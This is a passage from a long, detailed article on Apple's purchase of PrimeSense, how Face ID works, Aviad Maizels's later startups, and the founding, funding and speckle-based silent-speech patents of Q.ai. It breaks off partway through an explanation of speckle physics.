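Neither company confirmed a price. The July reports had put it at $280 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple confirms PrimeSense acquisition in rumored $360M deal*. In November, Globes first gave a range of $300 million to $350 million, then settled on the upper figure. AllThingsD's *Apple Confirms Acquisition of 3-D Sensor Startup PrimeSense* cited unnamed sources who put the price at around $360 million. The investment platform OurCrowd has since given a figure of around $400 million on its blog. That figure is the least reliable because it appears in passing in a description of an entrepreneur's previous company, and the same passage lists him as a founder of PrimeSense, which the 2013 reports do not. The best estimate is about $350 million, and the difference between that and $360 million matters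 little.

The investors gained most from the sale. Globes estimated that the five founders would receive $50 million to $85 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Confirmed* interpreted this as the amount for each founder, but five such shares would total $250 million to $425 million, leaving little or nothing for anyone else. As a total for all five, the estimate is between a seventh and a quarter of the sale price, which is plausible for a company that had raised about $85 million.

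In 2026 Globes wrote that investors such as Silver Lake had taken most of the money from the deal, and that Silver Lake had enjoyed the returns more than anyone else. The first claim fits the 2013 figures, but the second is doubtful. Globes had reported in 2013 that Silver Lake held 20 percent, which would have been worth about $70 million at a price of $350 million. Unless its contract entitled it to a larger share, Silver Lake would have made a profit of only $20 million on the $50 million it invested. Silver Lake's *PrimeSense*, a page in the firm's online portfolio, confirms that it invested in 2010 and sold its whole stake in 2013 but doesn't give the proceeds. The venture funds had invested much less at an earlier stage and probably made a better return per dollar.

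Shelach thought the sale was disappointing. He compared PrimeSense with Nvidia, whose annual sales rose from $735 million to $1.91 billion after it won a contract in 2000 to supply graphics processors for Microsoft's first Xbox. PrimeSense had seemed to be on the same path at the end of 2010, but he thought it had since lost some of its motivation and ability, and it sold for a "merely reasonable price".

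### The end of OpenNI

Artists, researchers and hobbyists who had built projects on PrimeSense's software lost out. In early 2014 OpenNI's website announced that it would close on 23 April. CDM, a site about music and digital art, blamed Apple's purchase and said the software would be difficult to save. Anyone could keep copying and distributing OpenNI's basic development kit, because it had an open licence. Many projects also depended on NiTE to track bodies and hands, but their developers had no right to redistribute it, even though PrimeSense had given it away free and Engadget had described it as open source. CDM noted, with some surprise, that Microsoft now offered developers better terms than Apple, though its software ran only on Windows. Occipital, which made a 3D sensor for tablets using PrimeSense's technology, maintained a version of the openly licensed software.

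### What people expected Apple to do

Most commentators thought of television first. Globes stated as fact that Apple would put the technology in a smart TV due in 2015, and saw a good chance that iPads would get it too, so that people could scan their bodies and order clothes that fit. AllThingsD mentioned a television set or a smartwatch. Forrester's *Apple Purchases PrimeSense, Opening Up New Computing Experiences* listed Apple TV along with mobile and wearable products, while Forrester's other article warned against assuming that Apple wanted the technology only for the living room. MacRumors had the longest list, including Macs, 3D scanning for printers and interactive displays in Apple's shops. It also noted that Apple had filed a patent in 2012 on using motion sensors to create a 3D interface for its mobile devices. Neither Globes nor MacRumors suggested unlocking a phone with one's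 face.

Most of PrimeSense's employees moved to Apple, which put its own name on the Tel Aviv headquarters. In September 2014 Maizels told Weizmann Magazine that he considered the deal a success, and he praised Apple for seeing things through and for the finish of its products. He said PrimeSense's vision would become "something even bigger than what we first had in mind" once Apple put the technology into a product. Less than four years earlier he had told Wrobel that he wanted PrimeSense to become a large, independent company. By 2014 he was calling startup life a "never-ending struggle" in which a company had to stay original and relevant or collapse.

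## 2013 to 2022: Face ID and Maizels's years between companies

On 12 September 2017, three years after Maizels gave that interview, Apple announced the iPhone X, which had no home button and so no fingerprint sensor. The owner unlocked it by looking at it. Apple called the recognition system Face ID and its front-facing module the TrueDepth camera. Apple's press release, *The future is here* (2017), lists the module's main parts as a dot projector, an infrared camera and a flood illuminator, which lights the whole face with infrared. The phone went on sale on 3 November, starting at $999.

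### How Face ID recognises a face

The fullest description of Face ID is Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017), a six-page paper from the month the iPhone X went on sale. Apple's security pages still follow it closely.

The camera starts looking for a face when the owner raises the phone or taps the screen, when a notification arrives, or when an app asks for identification. According to AppleInsider, a proximity sensor and an ambient light sensor then help determine how much light the face needs. The software also checks that the person's eyes are open and looking at the phone. Without this check, it would be easier to unlock a sleeping person's phone by holding it over them. The check is off for people who use VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader for blind users, and others can turn it off in the settings.

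The phone's infrared camera then takes a flat picture of the face, much like a black-and-white photograph, while the flood illuminator is on. It also photographs the pattern of infrared dots that the dot projector casts on the face, and the phone turns that into a depth map.

Kinect had no flood illuminator. Its projector covered everything in dots, which would clutter an infrared picture of a face, and its colour camera needed the lights on. The iPhone's flood illuminator lets the infrared camera take a clean picture of the eyes and mouth even in total darkness. It should also make the owner's face look more similar on a sunny street and in a dim bedroom, because part of the light always comes from the same place.

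Apple said in 2017 that there were more than 30,000 dots, though its current pages only mention "thousands". If 30,000 dots covered an area of 30 by 40 centimetres, they would be about two millimetres apart, which is close enough to follow the shape of a nose. Apple doesn't explain how the phone gets distances from the dots, but PrimeSense's version of structured light also used a projector, a separate camera and a random pattern.

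The depth map is mainly a defence against photographs. A printed picture of the owner could look right in an infrared image, but Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains that Face ID matches against depth information, which a print doesn't contain. A mask does have depth, so Apple trained a separate neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot masks and other fakes.

Apple also guards against someone feeding the phone false data. The camera takes its 2D images and depth maps in a random order, and each phone projects its own random pattern. A recording made with one phone would have the wrong dots for another, and probably the wrong order too. The phone digitally signs the data so the receiving part can check where it came from. PrimeSense's patents used randomness to make each patch of the pattern easy to locate. Apple mentions only the security benefit, though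 its random pattern could well serve both purposes.

### Matching and storage

The data goes to the Secure Enclave, a part of the phone's chip that apps and the rest of the system can't read. There another neural network converts the pictures and depth maps into what Apple calls a mathematical representation of the face. The phone stored similar representations when the owner set up Face ID and turned their head to show different angles. If the new one is close enough to the stored ones, the phone unlocks.

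Face ID's largest addition to what Kinect did was recognizing a particular person. Kinect's software had to find the elbows and knees of anyone who stood in front of it, so it benefited from ignoring the differences between people. Face ID has to use those differences to pick out one person, while ignoring a new beard or a pair of glasses. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Apple developed its matching networks with more than a billion images, including infrared and depth images collected in studies with participants' consent. Apple recruited participants of different ages, genders and ethnicities from around the world. Microsoft's early examples for Kinect had been far less varied.

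The phone discards the images once it has calculated the representations. It stores the representations encrypted, and they never leave the device, even in a backup. Apps receive only the result of the match.

A match also has to unlock the owner's files, which stay encrypted while the phone is locked. On a phone without Face ID, the Secure Enclave discards the keys to the most protected files each time the phone locks, and entering the passcode recovers them. With Face ID on, the Secure Enclave keeps those keys but encrypts them with an additional key, which it passes to its Face ID subsystem. A successful match releases the additional key. Restarting the phone, five failed matches, or 48 hours without unlocking destroys it, after which only the passcode works.

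After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new representation of the face for a while, which lets it follow gradual changes. If a match narrowly fails and the person then enters the passcode, the phone captures the face again and adds that capture to its stored data, treating the correct passcode as proof that the person is the owner.

### How often it lets in the wrong person

In 2017 Apple put the chance that a random person could unlock someone's iPhone X with Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000, compared with 1 in 50,000 for Touch ID, its fingerprint system. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* now gives the chance for Face ID as less than 1 in 1,000,000, or up to 1 in 500,000 if the owner has registered two appearances, because a stranger could then match either one.

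The chance of guessing a random six-digit passcode on the first try is also one in a million. If five strangers each tried to unlock the phone once, using up the five attempts, the chance that one of them would get in is about 1 in 200,000. At a rate of one in a million, about eight people in a city of eight million could open any given phone. The system works well against a thief, who is unlikely to be one of those eight.

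Apple's 2017 paper describes the probability of a false match as "different" for twins, for siblings who look like the owner and for children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. Apple's current pages describe it as "higher", and add that it rises further for these groups when the phone is set to recognise its owner in a face mask. Apple doesn't give figures for these probabilities and recommends a passcode to anyone who is concerned.

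On 4 November, the day after the phone went on sale, MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017) reported on customers' videos of brothers apparently unlocking each other's phones. The self-updating may explain some cases like these. If a brother narrowly fails to match and then types in the passcode, the phone can add his face to the owner's data and accept him more easily next time. The fault would then lie more with the assumption that whoever enters the passcode is the owner than with the depth camera. A few videos can't establish an error rate, and the one-in-a-million figure is Apple's own.

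### What had to shrink

Kinect's projector and infrared camera were about 7.5 centimetres apart, more than the width of an iPhone X. Apple had to fit its projector and camera into a small strip at the top of the screen, along with the flood illuminator and the ordinary front camera, as AnandTech's *Apple 2017* describes. With its projector and camera so close together, a scaled-down Kinect would have been a poor sensor for a living room.

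A phone has an easier task in one respect, since Apple recommends holding it only 25 to 50 centimetres from the face. Kinect's smallest depth step was about 11 millimetres for a player two metres away. In this type of sensor, the step grows with the square of the distance, so moving from two metres to half a metre makes it 16 times smaller. Cutting the gap to a third, or 2.5 centimetres, triples it. With Kinect's other characteristics unchanged, the step would be about 2 millimetres at 50 centimetres and half a millimetre at 25. These aren't the TrueDepth camera's real specifications, but they show why a sensor this small could be good enough for faces, even though it would have been hopeless at following a player across a room.

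Working at close range also helps in sunlight, which washed out Kinect's pattern. At half a metre, a projector's light covers a sixteenth of the area it would cover at two metres, so the dots stand out more. Apple designed Face ID to work outdoors, which Microsoft never needed from Kinect, a games accessory.

On the other hand, the projector now points a laser at people's eyes from arm's length, many times a day. Apple says the output is too low to harm eyes or skin, and the phone may disable the laser if the module is damaged. Battery life is also a limit, so the TrueDepth camera turns on only when needed, whereas Kinect could scan the room for as long as someone was playing.

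The computing hardware also had to shrink. Kinect used PrimeSense's chip for the depth map and the Xbox for body tracking. The iPhone X did everything on its own processor, the A11 Bionic, whose neural network section could perform up to 600 billion operations a second. Apple needed that power in the phone because it didn't want to send face scans to a data centre.

### Did PrimeSense lead to Face ID?

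Accounts differ on PrimeSense's role in Face ID. Bloomberg wrote in January 2026 that Apple acquired the startup "to develop Face ID". Globes wrote that the purchase enabled Apple to develop the facial recognition algorithm, among other things. GV, an investor in Q.ai, called PrimeSense's technology the foundation of both Face ID and Apple's depth cameras, while Calcalist says only that it became a cornerstone of Apple's depth sensing.

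Bloomberg's version has the least evidence. Apple gave no reason for buying PrimeSense, and the first iPhone with Face ID was still almost four years away. Apple may have had face recognition in mind, since people at PrimeSense had talked about sensors that would identify anyone in a room, and the company had built its Capri sensor to fit into phones. But Apple could just as easily have bought a team that was good at depth sensing and decided later how to use it.

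The best evidence connecting PrimeSense to Face ID is the later work of its engineers. Shpunt, who designed PrimeSense's original sensor, stayed on and became a Distinguished Engineer at Apple, working on perception systems, according to Calcalist. In 2021 he founded Lyte, which makes sensors for robots, with two other former Apple employees, Arman Hajati and Yuval Gerson. Gerson had also worked at PrimeSense. All three played a large part in developing Face ID's depth sensing, according to a Bloomberg story published in The Star as *Former Apple engineers launch 'visual brain' to help robots see* (2026). The story calls PrimeSense the "genesis" of what became Face ID.

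Bloomberg published that story the day Lyte came out of secrecy, and a connection with Face ID is good publicity for a sensor company. But the claim is specific about what the three men worked on, and it fits Shpunt's earlier career.

Some support also comes from inside Apple. Rony Friedman, who ran Apple's Israeli research and development centre for nine years, said at a conference that its engineers had worked on regular and depth cameras and had contributed to Face ID, according to Calcalist's *Apple taps Israeli chip veteran to lead new AI push*. Friedman was there to promote his centre, and said it was hard to find an Apple product without "some kind of Israeli touch". He doesn't seem to have mentioned PrimeSense by name. Depth cameras were PrimeSense's speciality, but the centre's engineers did not all come from PrimeSense. Some had joined through other acquisitions, such as the flash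 memory company Anobit.

Apple's ownership of PrimeSense's patents does not show that Face ID uses the inventions they cover. When Apple bought PrimeSense, it gained control of the patents, including the family that began with the 2005 speckle method. It could then use those inventions freely and try to stop competitors from using them. A PrimeSense engineer's name on an Apple depth-sensing patent would be better evidence, but only if the patent's earliest filing came after the sale. It would then show that the engineer was still working on depth at Apple, though not that the invention ended up in a phone.

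The similarity between the two devices is also only suggestive, because structured light existed before PrimeSense and another team could have arrived at the same combination of a projector, a camera and random dots. It is stronger evidence than it would otherwise be because Apple employed the person who had put that combination into tens of millions of Kinects.

### The other contributors

Facial recognition is the part of Face ID least connected to PrimeSense, so Globes' reference to the algorithm is hard to defend. PrimeSense's NiTE software tracked bodies and hands. Telling faces apart is a separate problem, and Apple bought another Israeli company that specialised in it.

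This was RealFace, which Apple acquired in 2017 and integrated into the technology behind Face ID, according to Calcalist. The purchase came at most about eight months before Apple unveiled the iPhone X. RealFace's team probably arrived too late to influence the projector and camera much, since Apple had to design them and then manufacture them in large numbers. The team could still have improved the matching software.

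Gidi Littwin, who co-founded RealFace, is now the chief technology officer of Hemispheric, a company that uses AI to interpret brain activity. Calcalist calls him a co-inventor of Face ID, and The Next Web's *A Face ID pioneer raised $52M to read the brain* says he "helped invent" it. Patent records support this. Patent Leaderboard's *Gideon Littwin* lists him as an inventor on Apple patents called "Biometric authentication techniques". One of them has 23 other inventors, which suggests that no one person invented the whole system.

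Journalists have credited different people with Face ID. MacRumors' *Apple Executive Behind Breakthrough Hardware Technologies to Retire* describes Steve Hotelling, an Apple vice president, as responsible for Face ID, multi-touch and Touch ID. Hotelling led Apple's camera engineering team and oversaw its work on depth sensing, so he has a good claim to credit as a manager. Becker's Hospital Review's *Inventors behind Apple Face ID test new brain-computer interface tool at Mayo* credits Maizels, Shpunt and their business partner Michael Shpigelmacher, apparently because the three had sold PrimeSense to Apple, though Shpigelmacher was not one of PrimeSense's five founders.

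In 2015 Apple also bought LinX, an Israeli maker of small multi-lens cameras, and Faceshift, a Swiss company whose software transferred a person's expressions to an animated character. People sometimes connect both purchases with Face ID. Faceshift's software seems closest to Animoji, the cartoon animals on the iPhone X that copy the user's expressions, while LinX's cameras could have helped measure depth from the front or back of the phone. Both suggestions are guesses based on what the companies made before Apple bought them.

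Apple also relied on suppliers for the parts. PrimeSense's engineers could design a projector, but Apple needed a factory that could make the tiny lasers for tens of millions of phones. In December 2017, Apple announced a $390 million award to Finisar, an American company that made lasers of the type the TrueDepth camera uses.

PrimeSense probably led to Face ID in the sense that its people brought their experience of making cheap structured-light sensors to Apple and helped build the depth camera. They had already started to shrink the sensor with Capri. PrimeSense is much less likely to have supplied the face matching, and the Secure Enclave was Apple's own. It is harder to say whether Apple could have built Face ID without buying PrimeSense. Apple had the money to hire or buy other depth-sensing specialists, but developing Face ID that way might have taken longer.

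### Maizels and Apple after 2013

Maizels's part in Face ID is less clear than Shpunt's. He ran PrimeSense in its first year and was one of four inventors of the speckle method, so he deserves some credit for whatever technology Apple acquired. Any work he did for Apple afterwards is undocumented.

The main evidence that Maizels worked at Apple for years is Calcalist's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion*, which says he founded Q.ai in 2022 "shortly after leaving Apple". The article gives no job title, team or dates for his time there. In a separate analysis, Calcalist wrote that Apple was "effectively bringing back" Maizels, who had "exited Apple via PrimeSense in 2013" before leaving to co-found Q.ai. That wording is confused, and since startups call the sale of a company an "exit", the writer may have meant only that he had sold PrimeSense to Apple.

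Other sources mention no job at Apple. Zonebourse's investor-database entry, *Aviad Maizels*, lists posts only at PrimeSense, Israel's defence ministry and Yeda, the company that commercialises research from the Weizmann Institute. A 2014 interview in Weizmann Magazine, ten months after the sale, doesn't give him a role at Apple either. In it he called Apple "they" and spoke about its plans as an outsider might, although an employee might have been just as careful. A biography in AgriTechTomorrow's *NewMoo Creates Casein in Plants for Crafting Moo-Free Cheese* (2024) calls him a serial entrepreneur and the former president and founder of PrimeSense, "acquired by Apple".

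These omissions don't prove much. The 2024 biography doesn't mention Q.ai, which he was running at the time, so it could have left out an Apple job too. The database has few dates and may be incomplete.

His other companies are a better reason to doubt that he was at Apple until 2022. Startupim's *Aviad Maizels*, an entry in a database of Israeli startups, lists him as founding two companies in about 2016 and another in about 2020. Three startups would be a lot for a full-time Apple employee, but it is possible, since Shpunt co-founded one of the 2016 companies and was probably still at Apple then. Maizels most likely stayed for a time after the sale, as founders often do, and left well before he started Q.ai. This is a guess, and a dated document from Apple or Maizels could easily disprove it.

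Apple patents that name Maizels don't alone establish that he worked there. When Apple bought PrimeSense, it acquired the company's pending patent applications and the right to file continuations, which are new applications that reuse an earlier description and keep its filing date. A patent names its inventors even if they left the company years earlier. Apple could therefore have filed a continuation of the 2005 speckle application after 2013 that listed Maizels as an inventor, even if he never worked there. The relevant date is the earliest one in the patent's family.

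### Bionaut Labs and two smaller companies

The first of the 2016 startups was Tiselia, based in Herzliya. According to Startupim, it was working on a data platform to reduce guesswork in medical treatment, had six employees and closed in April 2019.

Bionaut Labs has lasted longer. According to Startupim's *Bionaut Labs*, Maizels founded the Los Angeles-based company with Shpunt and Shpigelmacher in 2016. Shpigelmacher is chief executive. Bionaut's *Team* page lists Maizels as executive chairman, a position that usually involves more work than chairing a board but less than running the company.

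Bionaut makes robots less than a millimetre long that carry a drug to one place in the body. A swallowed or injected drug normally travels through the bloodstream, so most of it goes where it isn't needed, and the brain is especially hard to reach because the walls of its blood vessels keep many drugs out. A doctor would instead place the robot in the body and steer it from outside with a magnetic controller, which also operates its moving parts. The robot has no need for a motor or a battery, which would be very hard to make at that size. Bionaut can change the shape and surface of the robot to suit the task. Besides delivering drugs, it hopes to use the robots for minor surgery and for bringing back tissue samples. (The headline in Becker's calls this a brain-computer interface, which is wrong, as the robots don't read or send brain signals.)

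Bionaut has raised $69.2 million in three rounds, nearly as much as PrimeSense raised in total, from investors including Upfront Ventures, OurCrowd and Mayo Clinic Platform. But a medical company must spend much of its money proving that its product is safe before it can sell anything, and Bionaut is still at that stage. Becker's reported that it was testing the robots at a Mayo Clinic facility in Rochester, Minnesota, and wanted to begin clinical trials at five American medical centres. It is unclear whether any of those trials has begun.

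NewMoo, Maizels's third company from these years, is the furthest from his previous work. It grows casein, the main protein in milk, in plants so that cheesemakers can get it without cows. Startupim estimates that he joined in 2020, while Cultivated X, a news site about alternative proteins, dates the company's founding to 2021. Cultivated X lists Maizels as chairman and one of four co-founders, and reports that NewMoo raised $7 million in seed funding from investors led by Lool and Zora Ventures. The chief executive, Daphna Miller, had spent more than 20 years in marketing and business, including at the food companies Strauss, Tnuva and Nestlé, and the chief scientist was a plant geneticist. Maizels was still chairman in June 2024.

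## 2022 to 2025: Q.ai is founded and works in secret

Maizels was still involved with Bionaut and NewMoo when he started Q.ai in 2022, but he took a bigger role at Q.ai, as chief executive. He had held that post at PrimeSense for only about a year before Beracha replaced him. Yonatan Wexler became chief technology officer. Startup Nation Central's *Q (CUE)* (2024), an entry in a database of Israeli companies, lists Avi Barliya as chief operating officer, while Calcalist describes him as an artificial intelligence researcher; he may well have been both. They set up the company in Ramat Gan, next to Tel Aviv.

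### Yonatan Wexler

Wexler came from OrCam, which makes wearable devices for people who are blind or have trouble reading. Amnon Shashua and Ziv Aviram, who also founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started OrCam in 2010. Wexler ran its research and development division, which had about 200 employees when Analytics Insight interviewed him around the end of 2020 (*Exclusive Interview with Dr. Yonatan Wexler, Executive VP of R&D, OrCam Technologies*).

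OrCam's best-known product, MyEye, is a finger-sized camera that clips onto glasses. It reads printed text aloud and recognises faces, products and banknotes. It weighs 22.5 grams and does all its computing on the device, without an internet connection. Q.ai would face many of the same constraints, since its patents also describe a small device worn on the head all day. The main difference is that Q.ai's sensor points at the wearer rather than at their surroundings.

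Before he joined Q.ai, Wexler had also worked on separating one voice from others with the help of a camera. OrCam was developing OrCam Hear, a product for people with hearing loss, and Patent Leaderboard's *Yonatan Wexler* lists him as an inventor on OrCam patents for hearing aids that use voice or image recognition. One of his later patents with Maizels and Barliya is called "Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice".

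Before OrCam, he did research at the University of Maryland, Oxford, the Weizmann Institute and Microsoft, according to the University of Haifa's *Yonatan Wexler*. GV says he won the Marr Prize, the best-paper award at one of the main computer vision conferences.

In the OrCam interview, he said that deep learning lets a company "quickly achieve 70% accuracy on novel domains", but that getting from there to a real product takes knowledge and perseverance. He wasn't talking about silent speech, but there too an impressive demonstration can be far from something people would use to send a message. If a silent-speech device got 70 percent of words right, and its errors were independent, it would get a whole ten-word sentence right less than 3 percent of the time. At 95 percent accuracy per word, it would get about 60 percent of such sentences right, and at 99 percent, about 90 percent.

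### Avi Barliya

There is less public information about Barliya. GV calls him a serial entrepreneur who has built "everything from self-driving systems to lunar spacecraft", but does not name the self-driving company.

The spacecraft belonged to SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit competing for a $20 million prize for landing on the Moon. Privman, Aharonson and Barliya wrote in a 2014 Space.com article that the craft would land, then take off again and hop 500 metres, measuring the magnetism of the rocks on the way down and during the hop. Scientists wanted to know whether the rocks had recorded an ancient magnetic field from the Moon's core or had become magnetised in some other way, such as by impacts. The craft crashed on the Moon on 11 April 2019, according to The Planetary Society's *Beresheet1, a private Israeli Moon mission*.

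The Space.com article describes Barliya as a "science team investigator", which suggests that he worked on the magnetic experiment rather than the spacecraft. He doesn't appear among the engineers or scientists on SpaceIL's *The Beresheet 1 Team*. That list may be incomplete, or he may have left years before the launch, but GV's wording probably overstates his part.

His most relevant work may be *Expression of emotion in the kinematics of locomotion* (Barliya, Omlor and colleagues, 2013), a study of whether happiness, fear, sadness and anger change how people move their legs when they walk. The paper doesn't mention Q.ai, but the name is rare, so this is very likely the same Avi Barliya. The researchers tracked 41 markers on the bodies of 13 students and eight professional actors, recording 120 times a second. The students recalled a time when they had felt an emotion, then walked about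 five metres while expressing it.

Emotion affected walking speed most, and speed itself changes how the legs move. To separate the two, the researchers also had people walk slowly and quickly in a neutral mood. They found that emotion had its own effects. For example, the thigh swung through a different range than in neutral walking for every emotion except sadness. Q.ai's engineers would have a similar problem, because they needed to distinguish the small facial movements that correspond to a word from all the others a face makes. Globes' *Q.ai* reports that the company's patents also cover identifying emotions.

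Between them, the founders had experience with cheap optical sensors, wearable computers and the analysis of human movement. How they met is unclear. All three had some connection with the Weizmann Institute, where Maizels and Wexler had done research and Aharonson led the team behind SpaceIL's experiment.

### Aleph finds the company in the registry

Eden Shochat, a close friend of Maizels and a partner at the Israeli venture capital firm Aleph, would have been an obvious person for him to ask for money. Before Aleph, Shochat had been a partner at Genesis Partners, according to Fundación Bankinter's *Eden Shochat*, and Genesis had co-led PrimeSense's first large funding round in 2006. But when Shochat saw PrimeSense's video of full-body tracking in 2009, he was sure that it was either a mock-up or a selection of the best moments.

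Three of Shochat's colleagues noticed in Israel's company registry that Maizels, Wexler and Barliya held shares in a new company, and Shochat called Maizels to ask about it. Maizels said he hadn't approached Shochat because he didn't want to let a friend down. "This is most likely not going to work," he said, as Shochat recalled in an essay that Globes quotes.

The founders showed Shochat a prototype they had built themselves. He found it messy, but thought there was "signal" in it. He asked Liran Tam, a signal-processing engineer, whether the design could work. He also asked Yaniv Taigman, his co-founder at the face-recognition company Face.com, about Wexler. Taigman said Wexler was "the real deal", which Shochat had never heard him say about anyone.

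Shochat wrote this account after the sale, when he had good reason to tell a flattering story. But he includes his own mistake about PrimeSense and describes a founder who expected to fail, which makes his account more believable than most investors' recollections.

He advised Maizels not to take any "financing risk", because Q.ai was doing real research and would need enough money to last. Maizels had three leading venture firms compete to invest alongside Aleph and chose GV. In 2022, Aleph and GV jointly led the seed round, which is a startup's first substantial outside funding.

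Q.ai raised its Series A, the larger round that usually follows early progress, in 2023. Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins and Nabeel Hyatt of Spark Capital led it together, according to Shochat, and GV invested again. Hamid writes only that Kleiner led the round. The other investors included Matter Venture Partners, Corner Ventures, Samsung Next and Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family. Calcalist's *Why Apple paid billions for a company with no revenue* also lists Gradient Ventures, Google's AI fund and the second investor from the Google group alongside GV.

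### $25 million or $100 million?

Nobody has published a reliable total for what Q.ai raised. The day after the sale, Globes reported $25 million, using figures from PitchBook. Three days later it reported about $100 million, citing only "estimates". Calcalist has also published both figures, with the lower one as $24.5 million.

According to PitchBook, Q.ai had only one funding round, in 2023, in which investors bought 45.8 percent of the company at a valuation of $53.4 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors paid about $24.5 million, and the company was worth about $28.9 million before the round.

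This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since PitchBook may have calculated one of the numbers from the other two. The numbers also match only if the investors bought all their shares at a single price. If they had bought some in 2022 and others at a higher price in 2023, their stake at the 2023 valuation would have been worth more than they had paid. But GV and Kleiner, which took part, describe two rounds in different years.

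Startup Nation Central's entry has a similar problem. It records a single seed round of $24.5 million in June 2022, but lists Kleiner and Spark, which led the 2023 round, among the investors. Most likely, one round raised $24.5 million and the databases attached the investors from both rounds to it. The other round, perhaps with later unannounced investments, could then have brought the total to around $100 million. It is also possible that the two rounds totaled $24.5 million and the higher estimate is wrong.

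Staff costs give a rough check on the total. Calcalist and others reported that Q.ai had about 100 employees when Apple bought it. If each employee cost $150,000 a year and the company grew steadily from almost nobody to 100 people over three and a half years, its staff would have cost about $26 million, before it paid for any lasers, laboratories or patent lawyers. Startup Nation Central counts 263 employees, which would bring the cost to about $69 million on the same assumptions. So $100 million is the more plausible total, though both newspapers may have got that figure from the same person.

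### The "thought-based input device"

In its memo on the Series A, Kleiner argued that people had moved from keyboards and mice to touchscreens and voice recognition as computers became more portable, and that wearable computers would need another way to take instructions. It described a "thought-based input device" that would work by "directly capturing and interpreting our thoughts".

The sensor in Q.ai's patents can't do that, because it needs the face to move. Ynetnews' *The silent breakthrough* similarly confuses thoughts with facial movements. It describes sensors that pick up tiny cheek and jaw movements, then suggests that people might control their devices "possibly even through thought".

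The difference matters for one of Kleiner's main claims, that the device could provide the fastest connection yet between people and computers. Someone who mouths words still has to form them one after another, so silent speech is unlikely to be much faster than talking. It would be much faster than typing on a phone, but so is ordinary dictation. Its main advantages are that a person could use it in a meeting without being overheard, or on a noisy train where a microphone would work poorly.

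Kleiner may have been describing what it hoped Q.ai would make rather than what the founders had shown it. The published part of the memo doesn't mention lasers, skin or muscles. Hamid may have left such details out on purpose, since Shochat wrote that Apple wouldn't yet let him say what the company had built.

### What outsiders could find out

Q.ai's website had little more than a slogan, "In a world full of noise, we are creating a new kind of quiet." On LinkedIn, the company gave slightly more detail, promising "extremely high bandwidth, unprecedented privacy, accessibility, multilingualism and more", according to Ynetnews. Startup Nation Central listed the company under digital content production. Preqin's *Q.ai*, an entry in an investor database, describes a business that reduces noise pollution in homes and offices, which looks like a guess based on the slogan.

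Calcalist reports that Q.ai never formally announced its existence and didn't recruit publicly. The claim about recruitment is doubtful because SiliconANGLE (2026) found job postings on the company's website on the day of the sale. Q.ai may have started advertising jobs late, or Calcalist may have meant that the company ran no recruitment campaigns.

PrimeSense had started just as secretively, but it needed customers and was soon showing its sensor at trade fairs. Q.ai had no revenue and, as far as anyone has reported, nothing for sale, so it had less reason to attract attention.

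Q.ai's patents were public, though. By the end of September 2025, Wexler had 18 patents with Q (Cue), the company's legal name, according to Patent Leaderboard. Most also named Maizels and Barliya. Several had titles that described the technology, such as "Speech detection from facial skin movements" and "Earbud with facial micromovement detection capabilities", both issued in early 2025. Anyone who searched for the founders' names could have worked out roughly what they were doing about a year before Apple bought the company.

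### The call-up and the search for $200 million

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army called up about 30 percent of Q.ai's employees. The company may have had well under 100 employees at the time. For months, staff had to break off their weekly meetings with GV to run to bomb shelters. Tom Hulme, the GV partner who worked with the company, wrote that this slowed them down less than he could have imagined, and that they never complained. Calcalist's *We sped research that should have taken 20 years* repeats his account, but neither he nor the founders have said which work fell behind or how long the employees were away.

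The company was still in research and development in February 2025, according to Startup Nation Central. Before the sale, the founders tried to raise $200 million, twice the highest estimate of their total funding until then. Investors turned them down because the company had no sales, Globes reported. Calcalist says only that Q.ai had "recently explored raising additional capital". Neither newspaper dates the attempt or names the investors.

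Shochat doesn't mention the failed round in his essay and presents the sale as the founders' choice to give up independence so that their technology could reach billions of people. They may well have wanted that, but Globes' account suggests that they also had few other ways to pay for the rest of the work. Shochat had warned Maizels about this risk in 2022. The founders hired an investment house to look for a buyer, and it soon found Apple.

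## How Q.ai's patents read speech from skin

*Speech Transcription from Facial Skin Movements* (2023) is the most detailed public description of Q.ai's system. The application, by Maizels, Wexler and Barliya, became a US patent in March 2024 and covers the image processing, the neural networks and the training. Their European patent, based on a May 2022 filing and published on 13 May 2026, concentrates on the sensor and names a fourth inventor, Giora Kornblau.

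### Lasers on the cheek

An ear clip or glasses frame holds a small optical sensing head near the wearer's cheek. In the founders' main example, the device looks like a clip-on headphone, with the sensing head on a short arm where a microphone would normally go. They also suggest fitting it into the stem of a wireless earbud such as Apple's AirPods, which would put the sensor farther from the skin and narrow its view. Another option is a phone held close to the face.

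The head shines several laser beams onto separate spots on the cheek. The head stays at least 5 millimetres from the skin, and sometimes 2 centimetres or more. The spots cover at least one square centimetre, and preferably more than four, because the muscles used in speech pull on different parts of the face. Q.ai's filings define facial skin micromovements as movements of micrometres to millimetres, often too small to see.

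A sensor needs a wide field of view to cover that much skin from so close. Facing the skin directly from one centimetre away, a sensor with a 60-degree field of view covers a disc of about one square centimetre. At 5 millimetres it covers a quarter of that area, and would need a field of view of almost 100 degrees to cover the same disc.

Each spot produces its own secondary speckle pattern, and an array of light sensors, in effect a camera, records them. The patterns change as the skin moves, and the software analyzes those changes.

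The main European claim begins with a bracket for the ear, an optical sensor that picks up light from the face, and circuitry that turns the signal into speech. After the words "characterized in that", it adds the laser and the sensor array for secondary speckle. European patents normally put a combination that was already known before that phrase and the applicant's additions after it. Q.ai's protection therefore depends on the use of speckle rather than on the general idea of reading speech optically from the ear.

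Apple's patent application *Wearable Voice-Induced Vibration Or Silent Gesture Sensor* describes a similar device, which points a laser at the wearer's head and identifies commands from the way the skin deforms. It uses self-mixing interferometry, in which some of the reflected light re-enters the laser and alters its output. Maizels and colleagues cite a US application from 2020 that fits this description and is probably the same one. If so, Apple was interested in reading silent commands from skin with a laser at least five years before it bought Q.ai.

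### Why speckle responds to such small movements

If a mirror tilts by a small angle α, the beam it reflects turns by twice that angle. A rough surface like skin reflects a speckle pattern instead of a single beam, but a small tilt moves the whole pattern in much the same way. At a distance L from the skin, the pattern shifts by about

s ≈ 2αL

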